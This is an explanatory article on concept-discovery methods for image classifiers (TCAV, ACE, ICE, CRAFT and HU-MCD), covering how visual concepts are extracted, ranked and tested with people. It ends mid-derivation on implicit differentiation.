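# Concept discovery in vision models: how visual concepts are found, ranked and tested

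## What a visual concept is inside a network

Concept discovery methods find the visual patterns that an image-recognition model has learned to detect. The model is a neural network, which represents a photograph as long lists of unlabelled numbers. A discovery method searches these numbers for patterns that recur across many images and that a person can recognise as one thing, such as a wheel, a stripe or the colour red. It then ranks the patterns by how much each contributes to the model's answer. The aim is to learn, for example, whether a classifier identifies boats by their hulls or by the water around them, which a good test score does not show.

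Researchers call these patterns concepts, but the word has several senses. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of papers up to July 2023, distinguishes attributes that people define in advance, clusters that emerge from the network's own numbers, representative pieces of training images, and phrases from written descriptions of a class. Discovery methods work with the clusters, or with something close to them. Here, a concept is a recurring pattern inside the network whose examples look to a person like examples of the same thing, so the definition depends on human judgment as well as on the network.

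### From an image to a class score

A classifier takes in a picture and returns one score for each class. Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes. The first layer of a network computes a set of numbers from the picture's grid of pixel values, the second layer computes another set from those numbers, and so on, often through dozens of layers. Each number comes from one unit, called a neuron. As Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explain in *Zoom In* (2020), a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, using weights set during training, and passes it through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image, or for one part of an image, is called an activation.

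Later layers combine features detected by earlier ones. In InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier from the mid-2010s, Olah and colleagues found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers and for floppy ears and wheels in later ones. A dog-head detector draws on units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traces a similar chain in VGG-16, another older classifier, where one unit responds to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a small bird, the strongest contributions to that unit came from lower-layer units for feathers, threads or fur, and for horizontal structures.

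These activations contain many numbers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard classifier, and more than a million in one recent model. The ResNet50 numbers form a 7-by-7 grid of image positions with 2,048 numbers at each, so we can speak of the activation of a patch as well as of a whole image.

The final step is simple by comparison. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write the raw score for class *k*, its logit, as a weighted sum of the last activation *a*:

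logit_k = w_k · a + b_k

Here w_k is the list of weights for the class, b_k is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum over all classes. In a toy network with three classes, logits of 4 for zebra, 2 for horse and 0 for cab become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

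### Directions, and the trouble with single neurons

An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a list of 2,048 weights, and moving along it changes the neurons' values in proportion to those weights. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction. With three neurons, for example, the dot product of the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 + 0×2 = 2.6. If the direction stands for a concept, researchers call it a concept vector or concept activation vector (CAV), and 2.6 is the concept score of the image or patch that produced the activation. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

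Neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts, and some neurons match a single concept. Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence that a family of InceptionV1 neurons detects curves. When they rotated an image that strongly activated one of these neurons, it gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. But the same network contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers generated to activate 4e:55 as strongly as possible contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler feature that they all share. So a high value of 4e:55 doesn't show which of these is in the image.

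Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in several patterns. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find directions easier to interpret than neurons. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the experiments and passed the attention checks. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new images. The participant had to choose the new image that shared the pattern of the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The unit was either a neuron or a direction that an algorithm had learned from the same layer.

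On ResNet50, people chose correctly in 85.1% of trials for learned directions and 76.2% for neurons. On VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. People also did better on learned directions in deeper layers, but the researchers found no significant trend for neurons. These figures come from a version of the test meant to stop people from answering by object category alone (if all nine images show fish and none of the contrasting ones do, one can answer without spotting any pattern), though Colin and colleagues concede that this control worked only in part. They also matched each neuron with one direction, the one that was most often strongest on that neuron's top images, so the result does not measure how readable a whole dictionary of directions would be. Neurons were less readable than learned directions in these two networks, but 76% is well above chance, so many neurons are readable.

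### What a heatmap leaves out

The older way to explain a classification is a heatmap over the picture. One common kind, the saliency map, takes the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the logit changes as the pixel's value changes, and highlights the pixels where the derivative is large. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes heatmaps as providing the "where" but not the "what". A heatmap of a zebra photograph may highlight the animal's flank, but the same pixels contain stripes, black-and-white contrast, short hair and the outline of a horse, and the map doesn't show which of these matters. Each heatmap also covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants to know how the network classifies zebras in general has to go through many maps by hand.

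There is some evidence that heatmaps are unreliable even for showing which part of an image a network relies on. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a small set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy held up, it had been relying on the object. They also showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption were to the model. People correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The object and caption were in different parts of the picture, which should have favoured a method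 that shows location. However, the study was small and covered two kinds of saliency map from 2017.

### TCAV: testing a concept that a person supplies

The same paper proposed an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which was later presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. TCAV requires labelled examples of the concept but no change to the network. It can be used to test, for example, whether stripes matter to the class zebra.

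1. An analyst collects pictures of striped things, and a second set of random pictures. In one of the paper's tests 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records their activations at a chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space.
4. The direction perpendicular to that surface, on the striped side, is the concept vector *v* for stripes.
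5. For each zebra photograph the analyst computes how fast the zebra logit rises when the activation moves a tiny step along *v*. This is a directional derivative, the dot product of *v* with the gradient of the logit.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which that derivative is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with a positive derivative) / (number of zebra images)

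If the derivative is positive for 8 of 10 zebra photographs, the score is 8/10 = 0.8. Only the sign counts, so eight tiny positive values and two large negative ones also give 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the derivative.

A random set of pictures also yields a vector with a score, so the paper repeats the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. It keeps a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction. In one GoogLeNet layer, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test rejected it.

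With that filter in place, Kim and colleagues found that red was important to fire engines and stripes to zebras in two Google classifiers. They also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the apron class, although no one had trained the networks on gender. On the captioned photographs, where they knew roughly what the answer should be, TCAV scores closely matched it. Results were more mixed for a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the scores agreed with the signs doctors use. At grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored high, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. That match between the odd score and the known error is encouraging, but the test involved only one model and one consulting doctor.

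Concept vectors remained in use after the networks on which Kim and colleagues tested them had been replaced. By 2025 the main obstacle was that training hundreds of classifiers on activations with up to a million numbers is slow. Instead of training a classifier, Schmalwasser and colleagues take the mean activation of the concept pictures, subtract the mean activation of all the pictures, and scale the result to length one. Under fairly strong assumptions about how the activations are distributed, this gives the same direction as the classifier. In their tests it was 46 times faster on average, with similar results.

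### From testing concepts to finding them

However fast TCAV runs, its main limitation is that a person has to guess the concepts first. An analyst who tests stripes, dots and mesh on the zebra class gets a score for each but learns nothing about the influence of grass or a photographer's watermark. In the experiment with captioned photographs, the researchers knew to test for captions because they had added them. Nobody has that advantage outside an experiment. Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts can be mildly related to a prediction while the critical one remains undiscovered. Kim and colleagues ended their paper by raising the possibility of identifying concepts automatically. Two years later, ACE became the first prominent method for doing so, by clustering pieces of images.

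TCAV starts with a named concept and then finds a vector for it. A discovery method finds the vectors first, and someone then looks at the images that score highest on each and tries to say what they have in common. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that people still have to do the labelling, and that some of the results may not fit any label.

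Fel and colleagues showed that the main methods up to 2023, different as they look, all go through the same two steps. The first is extraction. One feeds the network many images of a class, stacks their activations as the rows of a table *A*, and looks for a small set of concept vectors from which every row can be rebuilt approximately:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

*V* holds the concept vectors, together called the dictionary. *U* holds the concept scores, which measure how much of each vector goes into each image. The methods differ in the restrictions they place on *U* and *V*. A strict restriction allows only one concept per activation, while sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary, allow a few. The second step, ranking, assigns each concept vector a number for its importance to the class. ACE used the TCAV score, and later methods introduced other measures. The ranking can be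 changed while keeping the same dictionary.

### Four claims about a concept

Suppose a method returns a vector whose top images all show wheels, and ranks it first for the class cab. The conclusion that the model recognises cabs by their wheels combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- The concept can be read from the activations. A linear classifier that separates wheel images from others is evidence for this, provided the test uses images that the classifier did not train on. With 60 images and 100,352 numbers for each, it can separate almost any two groups in its training set, wheels or no wheels.
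- People recognise it. The trials of Colin and colleagues measure this directly, by asking whether someone who has seen the top images can pick out a new one.
- It ranks as important, by some stated measure. Recognition does not guarantee this, and importance does not bring recognition with it. In ResNet50 Colin and colleagues found no significant difference in importance between the learned directions and the matching neurons, although people recognised the directions more reliably.
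- The model uses it. To show this, someone has to change the concept, in the picture or in the activations, and see whether the output changes. A TCAV derivative describes an infinitely small step, which leaves open what happens when the wheels are gone.

The first claim and the last are the easiest to confuse. Kim and colleagues could read colours accurately from every layer of the network they examined. But a classifier can encode a cab's colour up to its last layer without that information affecting the score for "cab".

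## Finding concepts by clustering image segments: ACE

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) takes its example pictures from the class itself. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut photographs of a class into pieces, grouped the pieces that produced similar activations, and used each group as the set of concept pictures that TCAV needs. For the class police van, the top-ranked groups included tyres and the police logo, although no one had supplied examples of either.

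Ghorbani and colleagues set three requirements for a concept, which they offered as a starting point rather than a complete definition:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. A single pixel fails this, while a patch of fur may pass.
- Coherency: the examples look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts.
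- Importance: the network needs the concept to classify images of the class correctly.

The first two requirements are hard to define precisely. In a published review for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called them ill-defined. The reviewer pointed out that cars are a meaningful concept even though two cars can look very different.

### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

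Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1, for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 50 training photographs of each. The SLIC algorithm divided each photograph into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It did this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, because a segment small enough to isolate a texture is too small to hold a whole object. Each photograph yielded 145 segments, so each class yielded 7,250. Segmentation networks available at the time gave better segments, but SLIC was faster and worked at any resolution. The researchers accepted that some of its segments would be meaningless or contain several things.

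Inception-V3 takes images of one size, so ACE crops each segment, fills the area around it with grey, and stretches the result to that size without preserving its proportions. It then runs the image through the network and records the activation at a late layer, mixed_8. The researchers tried several layers and chose this one as a compromise, since earlier layers are better for matching textures and colours, and later ones for matching objects.

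The next step uses k-means clustering to group segments whose activations are close together, measured by straight-line distance in activation space. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, here 25. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Earlier research had found that straight-line distance in the late layers of ImageNet networks is a good guide to how similar two images look to people.

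ACE then discards most of the segments. In each cluster it keeps the 40 nearest the centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 survive. It also drops clusters that are too rare. With 50 photographs, a cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its segments come from more than 25 photographs;
- its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them;
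- it has more than 100 segments.

(The sizes must refer to clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments.) The rule keeps asphalt as a concept for police vans because it appears in almost every picture, and rejects grass that comes from a single picture. But ACE would probably also miss a watermark that appears in five of the 50 photographs, even if the network relied on it in those five.

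Finally, ACE learns a concept vector from each remaining cluster and ranks the vectors by TCAV score, the share of the class's images whose class logit rises with a small step along the vector. Ghorbani and colleagues note that another importance score could be used instead. As in TCAV, each vector depends on which random pictures are used to train it, so scores can shift from run to run. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) offers rules for how many random pictures are needed to keep the scores stable.

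### Tests with people

Ghorbani and colleagues checked coherency with an intruder test. Thirty participants looked at six images at a time and tried to pick the one that showed a different concept from the rest. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about concepts from a hand-labelled dataset, in random order. They found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones, where guessing would give 17%. Participants found both sets easy, and the scores are too close to the maximum to show which set is more coherent.

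To test whether the concepts were meaningful, the researchers asked 30 participants which was more meaningful, four segments of one concept or four random segments from the same class. Participants chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word, and on average about 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both groups clearly saw the same thing but named it at different levels, so 56% probably understates how far people agreed.

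A later study with a harder task gave much lower figures. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people a picture with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, and asked which concept the region belonged to. For ACE's concepts, participants answered correctly 42.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and rated 45.7% of the concepts as recognisable. For the researchers' own method, HU-MCD, they answered correctly 70.2% of the time and rated 67.1% of the concepts as recognisable.

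Part of the gap between 99% and 42.9% comes from the different tasks. An intruder is easy to spot among five matching images, but five concepts from one class can look very similar. Ghorbani and colleagues found that ACE may return near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, with similarly high scores. A participant could recognise all three as ocean and still match a region to the wrong one. Near-duplicates do not explain why people failed to recognise more than half of the concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues used a different network (ResNet50), covered only ten classes, and were testing a competitor of their own method. Even so, the 2019 scores look like a poor guide to how readable ACE's output is in general.

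### Adding, removing and rearranging concepts

To check more directly whether the network depends on the top-ranked concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues altered 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. They segmented each image, assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled, and then added or removed concepts in order of importance. Adding only the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

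Both results support the ranking, though images with missing pieces are unusual, and the holes may cause some of the errors. The result for adding concepts also did not hold in a similar test by Grobrügge and colleagues, who used ResNet50 and 500 images from ten classes. When they started from a fully masked image and revealed ACE's concepts from most to least important, accuracy rose hardly faster than it did in random order. ACE was at some disadvantage because it uses one ranking for the whole class, while HU-MCD ranks concepts separately for each image.

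In another test, Ghorbani and colleagues discarded the layout of the picture. For each class, they made 100 collages by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank image. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 classes, including zebra and liner, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. The paper puts chance at 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%, so 40% is still 400 times chance.

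For those 20 classes, the right pieces were usually enough for Inception-V3 to recognise the class, even without the right arrangement. This agrees with other research from 2018 and 2019, which found that ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape and that a classifier restricted to small local features does surprisingly well. Inception-V3 may still use arrangement in an intact photograph, where both the pieces and their arrangement are available. Some collages may also contain nearly complete objects, since the researchers intended the coarsest segments to capture objects as well as parts. A collage with a whole lionfish in it is a weak test of whether the network needs the fish's parts in the right places.

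### Jerseys and basketballs

Many of ACE's rankings match what a person would expect. For police vans, the lettering "Police" was important and the asphalt under the van was not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats, which is less obvious, but both are parts of the carousel. For the basketball class, however, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked for this class. In the collage test, pieces of jersey also seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball".

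These observations are good evidence that Inception-V3 uses jerseys to recognize basketball, and the training photographs suggest why. But they do not show that the network makes no use of the ball, or that it would fail on a ball lying alone on a court. Since TCAV counts only the signs of a concept's effects, not their sizes, the top concept may still have a small effect on each image. The count of 48 in 50 describes the training data, and a network could learn from the same photographs without using the jerseys. The removal test does change the images, but it does not isolate the jersey, because it removes five concepts at once and averages the result over 100 classes. Settling the question would require editing the jerseys out of basketball photographs while leaving the balls, then removing the balls while leaving the jerseys, and comparing the change in the logit.

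The same gap appears when people use ACE to look for faults in a model. In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) applied ACE to an Inception-V3 network that they had fine-tuned on leaf photographs from 38 classes of diseased and healthy plants. The network was 95% accurate on test images. ACE gave high scores to disease spots, but also to backgrounds and leaf shadows. Apple scab photographs tended to have a light purple background, and photographs of tomato leaves with spider mites a darker, grey-brown one. In the classes where the network performed worst, the top concepts were mostly background.

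Discovery has a real advantage here, because a plant pathologist listing concepts for TCAV might well not have thought of the colour of the table. Amara and colleagues recommend collecting photographs with more varied backgrounds. They did not test whether swapping the backgrounds changed the diagnoses, so the reliance on background is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Pieces unlike any photograph

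A tyre stretched to fill the frame, with grey in the corners, looks unlike the photographs Inception-V3 was trained on. The network's activation may reflect the grey, the outline of the cut and the distorted proportions as well as the tyre. ACE learns a vector from such pictures, then uses it to compute derivatives for ordinary photographs. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) adds that the images are segmented without reference to the network, so a segment may not match anything the network represents as a unit.

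HU-MCD, which builds on MCD, still uses segments but changes how they enter the network. It replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a segmentation network trained on outlines drawn by people. Instead of filling the area around a segment with grey, it passes a mask through the layers along with the image. After the first layer, the method discards values that depend only on hidden pixels, so the segment keeps its original size and proportions.

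Grobrügge and colleagues tested how much the masking matters by replacing it and leaving the rest of HU-MCD the same. Their supplement compares it with grey filling at the original scale and with ACE's cropping and stretching. Masking did best in tests that add or remove concepts, and the two versions with grey did about equally well. The likely reason for the tie is that cropping removes most of the grey around a small segment, but stretching the segment does comparable damage.

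Other methods do without cut-out segments. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use square crops, which leave no blank area to fill. They argue that many current networks are already trained on crops, although the crops still have to be enlarged. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes a side-by-side comparison for three classes in which CRAFT's concepts are more distinct, such as vault, cross and stained glass for churches. This is limited evidence, because it consists of a few examples presented by CRAFT's own side. ICE (2020) works directly with the activations at each image position. *ECLAD* (2022) uses descriptors of local regions to show where a concept lies in a given picture.

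Even with better outlines, segments cannot capture every concept. *ConceptScope* (2025) notes that HU-MCD finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes. ConceptScope's sparse autoencoders separated commercial airplanes from military aircraft, and landing from flying. An outline cannot separate landing from flying because the difference lies in the state of the whole aircraft. Ghorbani and colleagues had already acknowledged that ACE covers only concepts that are groups of pixels.

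### The network as the measure of similarity

ACE groups segments by the activations they produce in the network under study, so if those activations don't reflect visual similarity, the segments in a cluster won't look alike. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports this failure in networks trained on CIFAR (small photographs) and QuickDraw (sketches) instead of ImageNet. On CIFAR, the segments within a concept had almost nothing in common, and pieces of background were clustered with arbitrary parts of objects. The paper attributes most of this to the networks' activations. The small size of the pictures may also have contributed, since each image had to be limited to five segments to keep the segments large enough to be meaningful. On QuickDraw, the segmentation also worked poorly on sparse grey drawings.

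Using the network to judge which segments are similar is defensible because the purpose is to explain that network. If it represents fur and dry grass in the same way, a good explanation should put them together. But a muddled cluster may reflect either the network's representation or poor segmentation or clustering. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran ACE on GoogLeNet and obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes. Many concepts for the class tiger cat looked like random patches, and they concluded that GoogLeNet had not learned a sensible representation of tiger cats. There is some support for this, since 11 images labelled "tiger cat" that the network classified as tigers did appear to show tigers. But poor segmentation or clustering could have produced the same patches, and we can't determine the cause from ACE's output alone.

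Ghorbani and colleagues list this ambiguity among ACE's drawbacks, but report that incoherent concepts were rare and never ranked in the top five for any of their 100 classes. That is reassuring about Inception-V3, though ACE's filters also favour coherent concepts by removing segments that fit a cluster badly. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* warns that pushing an explanation towards interpretable concepts can make a model seem more interpretable than it is. Later segment-based work has not solved the problem. HU-MCD still clusters segments by the network's activations, and Grobrügge and colleagues list the same mismatch between human and network similarity as a possible source of error.

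### One concept per segment

K-means places each segment in only one cluster, even if the segment shows several things. Suppose a segment shows part of a wheel on asphalt, and its activation lies at distance 5 from the centre of the wheel cluster and 6 from the centre of the asphalt cluster. ACE gives it a score of 1 for wheel and 0 for asphalt. Every row in the table of concept scores *U* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, whether the segment is a perfect example or borderline.

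Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that ACE loses information about how far each segment is from its cluster's centre and about the segments it discards. This makes it hard to turn ACE's concepts back into activations and check whether the network would still give the same answer. The ranking may put jerseys above the ball, but it doesn't measure how much of the network's evidence for basketball lies in discarded segments. Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, and later CRAFT use graded scores instead of assigning each segment to a single cluster, so one patch can be mostly wheel and partly asphalt.

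## Finding concepts by factorising activations: ICE and CRAFT

ICE and CRAFT get their graded scores by factorising the table of activations *A*, which means writing it approximately as the product of two smaller tables, the concept scores *U* and the dictionary *V*:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

To rebuild a patch's activation, one multiplies each concept vector by the patch's score for it and adds up the results.

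K-means, the clustering step in ACE, also fits this form. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues compared it with two older statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). All three look for the *U* and *V* that minimise the squared reconstruction error,

‖A − U Vᵀ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *A* and those of the rebuilt table. They differ only in what they allow *U* and *V* to contain:

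- K-means allows a single 1 in each row of *U*, with zeros elsewhere.
- PCA requires concept vectors of length one at right angles to each other. Vectors and scores may contain negative numbers.
- NMF allows no negative number in either table.

Sparse autoencoders, which allow a few non-zero scores in each row, are a fourth case.

### A wheel, some asphalt, and both

For example, a layer with three neurons might give a wheel patch the activation (2, 0, 1), an asphalt patch (0, 3, 0), and a patch showing a wheel on asphalt (2, 3, 1). Each method may use two concepts.

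K-means has to put two of the patches together. The closest pair is the plain asphalt and the wheel on asphalt, at a distance of √5 ≈ 2.24, so these two share a cluster, and K-means rebuilds both as their mean, (1, 3, 0.5). Both reconstructions therefore include half of the wheel's activation, although the mixed patch contains a whole wheel and the plain asphalt contains none.

NMF can use (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) as its concept vectors. The mixed patch gets a score of 1 for each, and the reconstruction is exact because (2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 0) = (2, 3, 1).

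PCA also reconstructs the activations exactly here, but its vectors are harder to interpret. Without the usual first step of subtracting the mean activation, they are roughly (0.44, 0.87, 0.22), a mixture of wheel and asphalt, and (0.78, −0.49, 0.39), which is wheel minus asphalt. The plain asphalt patch scores 2.61 on the mixture and −1.48 on the difference. Weighted by these scores, the two vectors add up to the patch's activation, but it's unclear what a picture with −1.48 of a concept should look like. In NMF one concept can't cancel another, so every concept with a positive score adds something to the patch's activation.

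If the activations contain no negative numbers and each method finds its best solution, PCA reconstructs them at least as well as NMF, and NMF at least as well as k-means, for the same number of concepts. NMF can match k-means because any k-means solution also satisfies NMF's constraint: its scores are 0 or 1 and its centres are averages of non-negative numbers. PCA can match NMF because requiring right angles between directions doesn't limit which reconstructions are possible. If low error were all that mattered, there would be no reason to use k-means or NMF.

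PCA and k-means have other weaknesses. PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every photograph of the class, as Fel and colleagues point out. K-means groups activations by position. A faint wheel at (1, 0, 0.5) and a strong one at (4, 0, 2) point in the same direction, but k-means may assign them to different clusters and produce two concepts for the wheel. NMF can represent both with one concept, (2, 0, 1), and scores of 0.5 and 2.

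In NMF, finding the best *U* and *V* together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large table. Finding one table with the other fixed is a standard problem that computers solve reliably, so the usual algorithms alternate between the two until the error stops falling. They may settle on a solution that isn't the best, and several solutions may be equally good. Suppose the data contain (2, 3, 1) and (2, 6, 1) but no plain wheel or plain asphalt. NMF can rebuild both patches exactly from a wheel vector and an asphalt vector, or by using the two mixed activations as the concepts. The error is zero either way, so minimising it doesn't favour the more readable solution. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues report that their results varied little from run to run, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

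### ICE: concepts that keep their place

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) applies NMF to the grid of activations that a convolutional layer produces for a whole photograph. ResNet50's grid is 7 by 7, so 100 photographs of a class give a table of 4,900 rows, one per grid position. Factorising the table gives each position a score for every concept. A photograph's 49 scores for one concept form a coarse heatmap, which Zhang and colleagues rescale to run from 0 to 1, highlighting the areas above 0.5. They also average each concept's scores over the positions in each photograph and use the photographs with the highest averages as examples of that concept.

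The method is invertible in the sense that *U Vᵀ* is again a table of activations, which one can pass through the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last grid, after which ResNet50 only averages over the positions and takes a weighted sum for each class. The logit for class *k* then splits into one term per concept, plus a remainder:

logit_k = ū₁(v₁ · w_k) + ū₂(v₂ · w_k) + … + r_k + b_k

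Here ū₁ is the photograph's average score for the first concept, v₁ is that concept's vector, and w_k and b_k are the weights and the constant for class k. If the average score for wheel is 1.5 and the dot product of the wheel vector with the cab weights is 2, the wheel concept adds 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the cab logit. The remainder r_k is the contribution from the part of the activations that the concepts don't reconstruct. ACE has no such term for the segments it discards.

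To find out which method gives the most recognisable concepts, Zhang and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 157 completed the study. Each person saw concepts from one of the three methods, for one of three networks, and had to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues later used the same task for ACE.

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74.4% of the time with NMF, 66.3% with k-means and 37.8% with PCA, where guessing would give 20%. In the same order, the figures were 62.6%, 44.8% and 40.0% for Inception-V3, and 81.1%, 78.6% and 57.0% for a ResNet50 that identifies bird species. NMF's lead over PCA was statistically significant for all three networks, but its lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3.

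The study therefore gives strong evidence against PCA but weaker evidence for NMF over k-means. With about 17 people in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference of eight points. It also did not test ACE itself. The k-means groups saw clusters of grid activations, which Zhang and colleagues assumed would resemble ACE's clusters of segments. This isolates the effect of the factorisation but leaves out the cut-outs that cause some of ACE's problems.

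Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the PCA and NMF groups both reported an average confidence of 78%, although the PCA group was right only half as often. Kim and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with saliency maps. Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and their descriptions were significantly more alike with NMF than with PCA only on the bird images.

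When people must choose one of five candidates, near-duplicates such as ACE's ocean surfaces lower a method's score. *ConEx* (2026) uses a variant in which 58 participants can select up to three candidates, or none.

### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and heatmaps

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) starts with the photographs that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because Fel and colleagues wanted to explain the network, including its mistakes. It cuts these photographs into crops and averages each crop's activations over the grid, so each crop gives one row of the table. NMF then extracts the concepts, 25 per class in the paper's experiments, and CRAFT ranks them by Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when a concept's score changes.

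ICE stacks the activations from all positions in one table without recording where each came from, so identical activations get identical scores wherever they occur. Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as different concepts. This seems overstated, because grass would split in two only if the network itself represented it differently at the top and the bottom. The clearer difference between the methods is that each row of the table describes a single grid position in ICE and a whole crop in CRAFT.

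To check that the concepts come from what the network has learned, Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights. The concepts it found for the class "chain saw" mostly reflected colour, whereas those from the trained network included the engine, the saw blade, a human head and a tree trunk.

CRAFT's recursive step splits up concepts that mix several things. To separate the classes, a classifier's final layers draw activations from the same class together, which can blend concepts that were separate in earlier layers. For a concept that is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it, records their activations at an earlier layer, and applies NMF again. The new vectors are sub-concepts of the original.

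Fel and colleagues tested this step with 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who don't. One task was to find the intruder among five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. The machine-learning group found it 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.18). The other group scored 61.1% and 67.0%, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.043). In another task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which it fitted better. Participants in both groups picked the sub-concept about three times in four, but this is weak evidence because a crop will usually resemble a narrow set that contains it more than a broad one. Overall, the recursion seems to help a little.

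### Tracing a concept back to pixels

ICE's grid of scores shows where a concept is, but CRAFT averages over the grid and has to locate the concept another way. Many heatmap methods require the rate at which a number changes as each pixel changes. For a concept score, the chain rule splits this rate into how fast the activation changes with the pixel, which standard software computes, and how fast the score changes with the activation. The second rate is hard to compute because the score comes from a search for the best fit, so there is no simple formula to differentiate.

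Implicit differentiation gets around this by using the equations that hold at the end of the search. In the example with wheels and asphalt, suppose a new patch has activation (a₁, a₂, a₃). At the best fit, and as long as the wheel score *u* is positive, it satisfies

5u = 2a₁ + a₃

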